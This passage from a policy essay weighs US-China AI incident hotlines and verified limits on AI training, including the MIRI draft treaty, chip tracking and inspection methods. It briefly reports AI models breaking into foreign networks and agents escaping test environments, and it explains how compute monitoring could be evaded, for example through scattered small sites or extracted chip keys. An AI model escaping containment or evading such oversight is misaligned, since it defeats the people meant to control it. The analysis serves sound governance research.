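So under most of these designs, Beijing could have kept quiet about both breaches without breaking any promise. A better rule would require notice of any event that the other government could mistake for an attack. Any unauthorized entry by an AI system into the other country's government networks or infrastructure would then count, even if it did no damage. This might produce more notices than officials are used to, since OpenAI alone has notified more than 100 organizations, but most would need only a few lines.

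Even that threshold would not help Australia if the channel included only the United States and China. Elmgren and Koh prefer a bilateral channel because these two countries lead in frontier AI and because fewer parties are easier to coordinate. This is reasonable for a start, but Australia would have to rely on China to warn it separately or on the United States to pass the warning on.

The nuclear convention also shows how much a reporting threshold depends on detection. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe picked up a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Researchers later traced it to the southern Urals, most likely to Russia's Mayak nuclear plant, but Russia denied an accident there. The convention did not make Russia admit to one, but European governments at least knew from the monitoring that something had happened. An AI system that copies a few files and leaves may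 not be detected at all.

### Choosing the sender and receiver

Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department run the American end, with technical help from CAISI, the government's testing center. The State Department already hosts the American Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which Washington set up under a 1987 agreement with Moscow. According to Al-Sayed, the American and Russian centers are open around the clock and exchange notices required by arms control agreements. The Foreign Ministry could run the Chinese end, working with the Cyberspace Administration, which has good access to senior leaders. Alternatively, the Cyberspace Administration could take the lead, so that a warning would reach technical experts immediately.

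This arrangement would move the channel away from the Treasury, whose secretary proposed it. That seems right for daily operation, because the trade officials lack technical expertise.

The 48-hour scheme would use existing secure contact points and coordinate through the two countries' AI safety bodies. Xiao, the Tsinghua scholar, would also start with designated emergency contacts in the relevant agencies and set up a more formal arrangement later. She describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies and universities know the most about frontier AI while governments have the power to manage a crisis.

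That gap would slow every warning. In the Hangzhou example, the lab's engineers would tell their managers, who would tell the Cyberspace Administration. The message would then go to the Foreign Ministry, the State Department, CAISI and finally Hugging Face. If each handover took three hours, the six would delay the warning until 18 hours after the lab noticed the problem, while an attacker using AI can take over a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

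The lab may not tell its government at all. Al-Sayed considers this the main weakness of copying the nuclear centers. Governments own their nuclear weapons and know what they have done with them, but companies own frontier AI. The United States mostly relies on companies to volunteer information, and some of the 2026 breaches came to light only because companies reported themselves. California passed a law in 2025 giving large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, but a diplomat with a 48-hour deadline would need to hear much sooner.

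Al-Sayed even calls the nuclear model pointless unless governments also regulate AI companies and hold them accountable. Elmgren and Koh accept that domestic reporting is underdeveloped in both countries, but they would start building a channel anyway, because it takes time and the risks are growing quickly. Their advice is better, though companies should soon be required to report to their own governments too. A plan released in October 2026 by Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, includes both reporting of serious failures and a secure line to Beijing, according to IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China* (2026).

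Elmgren and Koh want civilian hosts because political disputes tend to disrupt military contacts first. But some of the most dangerous incidents will be military. TechSpot's *An AI hallucination nearly started a war between the US and China* recounts a CNN report that American forces nearly moved to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East in the spring of 2026 because of an AI error. The headline is probably too dramatic, since stopping one ship would not necessarily lead to war. Still, CAISI and the Cyberspace Administration could have done little about the incident, because neither has authority over a navy.

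Godek and Elmgren propose adapting existing defense channels for military AI in the physical world, such as drones and ships, and including cybersecurity officials from both civilian and military agencies in the new dialogue. This seems workable, especially if the two armed forces complete their planned memorandum on crisis communication. However, the civilian and military offices would need to talk to each other, because some incidents, such as a model breaking into a navy's network, would concern both.

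### Deciding what to disclose

A useful first notice could be short. Under the 48-hour scheme, it would state what went wrong, whether the developer had contained the system, what harm the system had done and what would happen next. It would also include a model card, in which the developer describes the model's abilities, tests and limits.

The card is usually public for a model already on sale. But if the model is still in training, like the OpenAI model in Australia's statistics service, a rival could use the card to judge how strong the lab's next product is. Labs would resist sharing it, and governments might back them. The notice would be almost as useful without the card, because Hugging Face needs to know how to find and block the intruder more than it needs the model's test scores.

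It is harder to decide when to disclose the method of entry. If the model got in through an unknown flaw in widely used software, describing the flaw would help the victim close it, but would also show the other government how to break into everyone else who uses the software. One solution is to send the victim's network addresses and the times of entry at once, and describe the flaw only after the software's maker has fixed it. This protects other users, but the victim would have to shut down more of the network in the meantime.

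Ruhl wants the governments to disclose much more. His model is the 1971 American-Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents, which also required warnings of some planned missile launches. An AI version could require notice of major training runs and new military AI systems. Such notices might prevent some misunderstandings, but they would also show each side how fast the other was developing AI. Neither government is likely to accept them in a first agreement, and a channel for reporting accidents can work without them.

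Al-Sayed worries that if governments quietly settle incidents between themselves, the public may never learn that a company was careless. The 48-hour scheme would keep reports confidential and free of penalties so that people are willing to file them. Public disclosure and protected reporting are compatible if the protection covers only the report itself, since investigators could still use other evidence against the company.

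### Confirming the report

A government that receives a notice has to consider that it may be a lie. Foreign policy specialists and military officials told The Washington Times (2020) they feared that new crisis lines with China could become tools of deception. Beijing might, for example, describe a spying operation as an accident at a private lab.

The recipient can check part of the notice without trusting anyone. If the Chinese notice lists the addresses the model used and the minute it entered, Hugging Face can compare these with its own records. A match would show that the sender knows about the intrusion, but not that the intrusion was an accident.

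The timing of the notice is better evidence of that. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American officials think an intrusion of this kind has a 20% chance of being an accident and an 80% chance of being espionage. Suppose also that Beijing would report 60% of accidents before the victim noticed them, but only 5% of spying operations, since spies have little reason to reveal an operation that is going well. After an early notice, the chance of an accident is

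**(0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 75%**

A notice that comes after the Americans have complained is much weaker evidence of an accident. A spy agency that has been caught has a strong reason to call what it did an accident, so the 5% might rise to 50%. The chance of an accident is then only about 23%, hardly more than before the notice.

A government could sacrifice a minor operation to make its notices look honest, though doing this often would mean losing many operations. The larger problem is that labs may take weeks to notice what their models have done. The 48-hour scheme sets its deadline from the incident, so a lab that finds out on the tenth day has already missed it. It would make more sense to start the 48 hours when the lab discovers the breach, and to require the lab to keep records showing when that was.

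Later reviews could catch some lies. The 48-hour scheme would give the reports to a joint group of developers from both countries, and Godek and Elmgren propose consultations after each incident. Developers could spot a technically implausible story, though Chinese and American engineers might find it hard to contradict their own governments in front of each other.

### Acting on an alert

Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries lack both shared criteria for sending a notice and a common understanding of how to respond to one. According to EconoTimes, he sees Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow as a useful example, but thinks a technical event could still be misread as an attack without shared criteria and an agreed response. He is right that a phone line alone would not be enough. Of the four designs, Godek and Elmgren's dialogue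 comes closest to meeting his objection, because its officials would negotiate the definitions and procedures before a crisis.

None of the designs sets out what the recipient must do. At a minimum, the recipient could confirm that it received the message, pass the technical details to the victim and name an expert for the sender to contact. The sender could stop the model, keep the model's records and send updates at fixed times. Neither would have to promise not to retaliate, a promise no government would make based on one message.

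The best-known precedent is the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow, which replaced telegrams carried by messenger with a teleprinter link. The idea had been raised without success as early as 1958, according to the Stanley Center (2020), and became urgent only after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. According to Ruhl, the Soviet embassy in Washington sent its telegrams through a Western Union messenger during the crisis, and the ambassador later recalled hoping that the messenger would not stop to chat with a girl on the way.

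Leaders first used the hotline between Washington and Moscow in a crisis during the Six-Day War of 1967. When Israeli forces attacked the American spy ship Liberty by mistake, American carriers launched aircraft toward it. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow what the planes were for, so that Soviet commanders would not think the United States was joining the war. The situation resembles an AI incident in that the other side could see an alarming movement but not the reason for it.

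Such cases do not prove that hotlines prevent wars. *Call Me Maybe*, a review for the charitable adviser Founders Pledge, found little evidence either way. Ruhl, who works there, explains that most crisis messages are secret and that nobody can rerun a crisis without the hotline.

The Reuters report *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) describes a much faster emergency. If an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network or launched a military cyber operation, either government might have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. A 48-hour report would come too late. The American and Chinese experts in the report therefore proposed a hotline for incidents with autonomous AI, a ban on AI touching nuclear systems, and human control of major cyberattacks, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats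 leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*. The two countries probably need both a fast line for these rare emergencies and a slower one for cases like the Australian breach.

### Silence in a crisis

The most serious objection to the channel is that Beijing may not answer. Washington and Beijing have had a leaders' hotline since 1998 and a defense telephone link since 2008. According to Elmgren and Koh, Chinese officials did not answer calls on the leaders' hotline after American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after the Hainan collision in 2001. The defense link requires 48 hours' notice for a call, so it is poorly suited to emergencies. An article in War on the Rocks concludes that China rarely uses the agreed links in a real crisis.

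The balloon dispute of 2023 is the closest precedent for a runaway Chinese model. On February 4, an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon that had crossed the United States. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked to speak with his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, who refused. China's defense ministry later said Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. Beijing refused the call even though it had an innocent explanation to offer, as it maintained that the balloon was a civilian craft blown off course.

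China has sometimes answered calls on the defense link. In 2020, American officials learned that Chinese commanders seriously feared a surprise attack, and General Mark Milley, then the top American military officer, reportedly used the link to reassure them. Beijing seems to answer when it wants reassurance and to refuse when it is angry or embarrassed, so it might refuse after an accident at a Chinese lab, which would be embarrassing.

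Ruhl argues that China's record is a reason to work harder on building the habit of using such links. Elmgren and Koh add that China has less reason to use the channel as leverage if both governments fear AI accidents about equally, and they see signs that both do. China's 2025 emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and Xi has warned of "technological loss of control". However, equal fear of AI accidents would not have made Wei answer the call.

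Written notices would help more because they do not require an answer. If an American model entered a Chinese ministry's network, Washington could send the network addresses and times of the intrusion even if Beijing refused to talk. Chinese engineers could then check them while their leaders remained publicly angry. Written notices would not help if a Chinese lab's model caused the incident and Beijing chose not to send one.

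Godek and Elmgren base their design on maritime talks held under a 1998 agreement, in which American and Chinese officers discuss dangerous encounters at sea and in the air. The talks did not prevent the Hainan collision in 2001, and China canceled a round after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022, but they resumed in April 2024. Godek and Elmgren conclude that the two countries can sustain a dialogue if it is regular, narrow and useful to both.

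Safety talks have a less encouraging record at sea and in the air. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft between autumn 2021 and autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. Many of those were probably deliberate, and safety talks do little to stop a pilot who has orders to fly close. AI accidents may suit this kind of forum better, because neither government wants its labs' models to enter foreign networks on their own.

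Regular use would also show whether the channel works before anyone needs it. Operators on the Moscow hotline tested it every hour, often by sending passages of literature. American and Chinese officials could exchange a short message each week about minor AI faults. If the Chinese officials stopped replying, the Americans would know not to rely on the channel in an emergency.

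## Proposals for verified limits on advanced AI

A limit on advanced AI would require both governments to give up some AI development, which an incident channel does not, so each would want proof that the other was complying. Neither government has proposed such a limit, but researchers have drafted several agreements for the United States and China to lead. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals. Four would ban training runs above a certain size, and the highest of these limits is a thousand times the lowest.

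### The MIRI draft

The strictest proposed limit comes from researchers at MIRI, who believe that superintelligence built with anything like current methods could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes an agreement of fifteen articles that would halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades, but let people keep using existing models.

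The draft limits the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, which developers can estimate in advance. According to the draft, limiting what a model can do would be better, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training.

| Operations in the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve |
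| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |
| More than 10²³, to improve a model older than the agreement | Banned |

These limits are low. DeepSeek's V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, three times the maximum. Scher and colleagues want a margin because better methods will make future models of the same size more capable. For the same reason, they would restrict research into more efficient training and better AI chips. They would allow exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

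Each country would have 120 days to put every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into a declared site. It would give an international technical body a list of the chips, update it every 90 days and announce any move two weeks ahead. A government that suspected a secret site could request a challenge inspection, and inspectors would have to be given access within 24 hours of the request's approval.

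Inspections would need the approval of an executive council that decides by consensus and whose first members are the United States and China. This is a weak point, because either country could veto an inspection of its own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this procedure, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. Even so, no country requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

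Enforcement would start with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, members could sabotage a project, seize its chips or bomb its data center, and the other members would promise not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression. This resembles the doctrine of deterrence by sabotage, except that the attacker would be enforcing an agreed rule and would have to justify the attack publicly. It seems unlikely that Washington or Beijing would keep that promise if its own data center were attacked.

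A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. Members would not have to police countries that never joined, but they would have to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable efforts to police them, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). MIRI argues that a coalition controlling cloud computing, advanced chips and the factories that make them could hold outsiders back.

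Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would cost industry a great deal, give up the American lead and create powers that governments could abuse, such as tracking researchers. They answer that the present course could leave superintelligence in the hands of ten people or fewer. Whether the agreement is worth these drawbacks depends mostly on how likely a catastrophe is, and experts disagree widely on that. In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more.

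### A lighter rule

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), gives an example of a milder rule. Developers would have to test each new frontier model for how much it could help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction, and reduce any unmanageable risk before releasing it widely. Training could continue. Shared testing standards, which Bessent has suggested discussing, are milder still. They need no verification if each country merely learns from the other's methods.

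A testing requirement needs verification because a lab could test a harmless model and release a different one. Inspectors would have to establish which model, data and code the lab had used, which is also much of the work of checking a training limit. But under a testing requirement they would only need to watch projects that use thousands of chips for months, and one case of cheating would probably do less damage than under a training limit.

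Testing can identify a dangerous model only after developers have built it, when someone could steal it or it could escape, as OpenAI's agents did from their test environments in 2026. Testing is the better choice for those who trust testers to recognize and contain a dangerous model, but MIRI does not trust them to do so.

### What a limit means in chips

An H100 delivers about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second during training, or 40% of its rated speed at 16 bits. Suppose a lab wants to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds. It needs:

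**10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8,640,000) ≈ 29,000 chips**

A limit on training looks enforceable because that many chips are expensive and hard to hide. But a run at MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ needs only 290 chips for the same 100 days. By this arithmetic, Horinger could complete such a run in under nine hours, and Colossus 2 in about half an hour. Inspectors would therefore need to monitor the chips at the largest sites all the time, because a run could start and finish between occasional visits.

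Better algorithms steadily weaken any fixed limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, the model that takes 29,000 chips today would take about 9,600 next year, then 3,200 and 1,100 in the two years after that. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement by a factor of about seven.

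The draft mainly restricts training because, in August 2025, existing models did not seem able to contribute much to AI research. That assumption is less plausible now that the leading labs have begun to automate their coding. If running an existing model can produce better algorithms, inspectors would have to monitor what people use models for, which is much more intrusive than monitoring training.

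A lab could also spread its chips across many sites. The table shows the 29,000-chip run divided among sites of different sizes, with Koopmanschap and Barten's account of how visible each site would be.

| H100s per site | Sites needed | Power per site | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 | 10 megawatts | Large cooling plant on a fairly small building; satellites can usually find it |
| 1,000 | 29 | 1 megawatt | Cooling equipment like a hospital's or hotel's |
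| 100 | 290 | 100 kilowatts | Fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 16 | about 1,800 | about 16 kilowatts | Practically none |

Splitting a training run across sites makes it slower, because the chips have to keep exchanging results. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) simulates an extreme case in which a developer tries to train a model like Meta's Llama 3.1-405B on sites of 16 H100-equivalents while the authorities search for the sites. The sites communicate over consumer internet connections thousands of times slower than those in a data center. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), Kryś, Sharma and Egan warn that new training methods need less communication, which makes scattered projects more practical and harder to detect or shut down.

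Using many sites also gives the authorities more chances to find one. If each of 1,800 sites had a 0.1% chance of discovery, the chance of finding at least one would be about 83%. But the MIRI draft allows anyone to keep 16 H100s without monitoring, so inspectors who found a site that small would still have to prove that its chips were working with others elsewhere.

### Ways to check

Inspectors would have two jobs: making sure that declared data centers do only what their owners report, and finding any that nobody has declared.

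**Counting chips** from factory to data center would show when new ones went missing. This is feasible because TSMC makes nearly all advanced AI processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they use, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Buyers could still use smugglers or shell companies, as Huawei did. Export licenses and sales records are a start, but no international register exists, and China would have to let foreigners track the output of its own chip factories.

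Chips already sold are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect around a million to remain unaccounted for even after more work. If each were as powerful as an H100, those million chips could carry out about 35 runs of 10²⁶ operations at the same time.

**Inspections** can establish how many chips a declared site has and what they are being used for. Inspectors could repeat part of a reported training run on a computer they trust and see whether the results match. They could also require slow cables between chips, since training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does. An owner might falsify records or move chips out before an expected visit. Nuclear inspectors already do similar work, but nothing comparable exists for AI. *Mechanisms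 to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical access can often make up for missing technology. Labs would probably resist such access because foreign inspectors would be well placed to steal their secrets.

**Satellite images and power records** can help find undeclared sites. In one test, a program that searched satellite images recognized every data center above 10 megawatts but missed all the smaller ones in its sample. Utility records can show that a site uses almost the same amount of electricity day and night, as data centers do, but smelters and cryptocurrency mines also follow this pattern. A developer could hide a data center among these sites or generate its own power. Any country with satellites can already take the images, but getting the records requires help from the other country's utilities. At a declared site, power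 meters could also show whether the chips were doing more work than the owner reported.

**Devices on or beside the chips** could continuously record how the chips are used. Some chips already have security features that engineers could adapt to log what the chips run. Separate devices could instead copy the data passing between chips, or measure power. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording everything that enters or leaves a cluster through its external connection. None of these devices can detect a chip in an undeclared building, and an owner might tamper with them or disguise one kind of work as another. Baker and colleagues conclude that it will probably be possible to circumvent such systems until engineers make substantial progress. Scher and colleagues expect that chip features able to resist a capable government would take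 two to five years to develop.

Records from declared sites could also help enforce a research ban. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that inspectors examine training data for signs of forbidden techniques, such as too much text written by other models. A secret lab might still invent a better algorithm but could not easily use it on the largest clusters.

**Informants** can reveal almost any violation, including secret research that uses few chips. The MIRI draft would offer them and their families asylum and cancel contracts that forbid them to speak. A government could respond by employing only a few loyal people, and a Chinese engineer who helped American inspectors would be in great danger under any treaty. Parts of such a system are developing in the United States, where the Senate passed a bill in May 2026 to encourage people to report chip smuggling,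 according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Senator Warner's office, 2026).

**National intelligence agencies** already spy on foreign AI projects and need nobody's permission. They might intercept messages, recruit an employee or break into a network. A careful government can hide its projects from them or feed them false information. Other countries may also not believe an accusation if the agency will not reveal its evidence.

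Even with all these methods, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a determined government could hide between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would need about 290 days for a run of 10²⁶ operations, which would give others time to discover it, but it could exceed MIRI's limit in three days. Governments could therefore verify a high limit much more confidently than a low one, though better algorithms would soon make the high limit less useful.

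### The dispute over tracking chips

Built-in monitoring requires trust in the chip's designer, and that trust is scarce. According to China Daily (2025), China's internet regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips when it questioned Nvidia about the H20 in July 2025. The regulator also claimed that American experts had said Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Fortune (2025) reports that Nvidia denied its chips had any such "backdoors."

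The regulator published no evidence that the H20 had such features, and Beijing also wanted Chinese companies to buy domestic chips. But the American proposals were real. Lawmakers had introduced the Chip Security Act, which included location checks, that May.

One method estimates a chip's location from the time it takes to answer a message. A server in a known place sends a request, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometers away. A smuggler can delay the reply but cannot make it arrive sooner. However, someone who extracted the key could answer from another machine. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, reports that developers have demonstrated this kind of check on H100s.

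American companies have given mixed messages about whether chip tracking is feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster's account does not show that the H20 contained such a feature, but it is unlikely to reassure Chinese officials.

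Some American critics also have doubts. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that location checks would give hackers a new way into the chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that a March version of the bill would let officials choose "periodic" audits instead, which owners could prepare for unless the audits were unannounced.

The bill's location checks would help Washington keep chips out of China, whereas an arms agreement would need checks that protected both countries equally. Scher and colleagues mention possible switches that would let each government permanently disable the other's clusters. After the H20 dispute, Beijing would probably see an American-made switch as a weapon, and Washington would distrust one made by Huawei. Devices installed beside the chips look more promising, because engineers from both countries could choose the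 parts and take samples apart.

### What carries over from nuclear arms control

Many of these ideas come from nuclear agreements. Under the START I treaty of 1991, Washington and Moscow declared their weapons and carried out hundreds of inspections in the first few years. A 1987 treaty on shorter-range missiles let inspectors outside former missile factories weigh or X-ray the trucks that left. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) watches nuclear sites with more than 1,400 cameras. Like enriched uranium, chips can be made in only a few places, so inspectors know where to begin.

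Taiwan does not belong to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts IAEA inspections under an arrangement that includes the United States and avoids the question of whether Taiwan is a state. Scher and colleagues think a similar arrangement could cover TSMC's factories.

However, the compute needed for a given AI ability falls as algorithms improve, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb stays about the same. The IAEA counts 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb. If that amount fell by a factor of three every year, 33 grams would be enough after five years, and the agency's accounting system would collapse. Slow diplomacy is therefore a bigger problem for AI than for nuclear weapons. START I took nine years of on-and-off negotiation. If the trend in algorithms continued that long, the 29,000-chip run would need only one or two chips.

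Chips are also harder to classify by purpose than nuclear missiles, which have no civilian use. The same cluster can answer customers' questions in the morning and train a banned model in the afternoon. Inspectors can confirm that a missile is gone by watching it being cut up, but a copy of a deleted model may remain on a portable drive.

The largest difference from nuclear arms control may be how much cheating each side can tolerate. Ten hidden warheads would hardly have mattered when the United States and the Soviet Union had thousands. If MIRI is right about superintelligence, one hidden project could be disastrous, so verification would have to be nearly perfect. People who expect a smaller danger can accept weaker checks, but they also have less reason to want a limit.

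An AI agreement could partly avoid this problem by starting with the largest training runs and leaving small ones alone until inspectors had better methods. The 1963 treaty on nuclear tests took a similar approach. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left out underground tests because they were hard to detect.

### Political prospects

Neither Trump nor Xi came close to accepting a limit of this kind in public in 2026. Trump's undefined "minimum guardrails" fall far short of one, and when he rejects global regulation, he probably has in mind something like an international body that could stop an American training run. Xi's demand that AI stay under human control is compatible with a limit but does not call for one. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) advised in September against either expecting the two leaders to slow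 AI down or ruling it out. That still seems right, since both have changed course quickly when they saw an advantage.

Each government would have a good reason to refuse a verified limit. The United States would give up the chance to extend its lead, and China would have to stop while it was still behind. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing will never accept permanent second place. He wants Washington to be ready to threaten China's AI development to win a limit that binds both countries. He is probably right about second place, but the threat could provoke retaliation like China's rare-earth controls of 2025.

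Winning support for unilateral restraint would be no easier. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and they describe stages that could lead to it. The first stage includes a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and similar systems. In the second, the two governments would set up secure communications, warn each other before large training runs and exchange confidential lists of data centers. So far the governments have agreed only to the secure communications.

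A serious accident could quickly persuade American and Chinese leaders to want a limit on advanced AI, much as the Cuban missile crisis made the Moscow hotline urgent. But most of the devices for checking that limit would not exist yet. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programs and having outside experts try to defeat the equipment. The United States and China could start with one small data center each, running nothing secret, and let the other country's engineers try to cheat the monitors. Both governments would learn which devices they could rely on without having to promise any limit.
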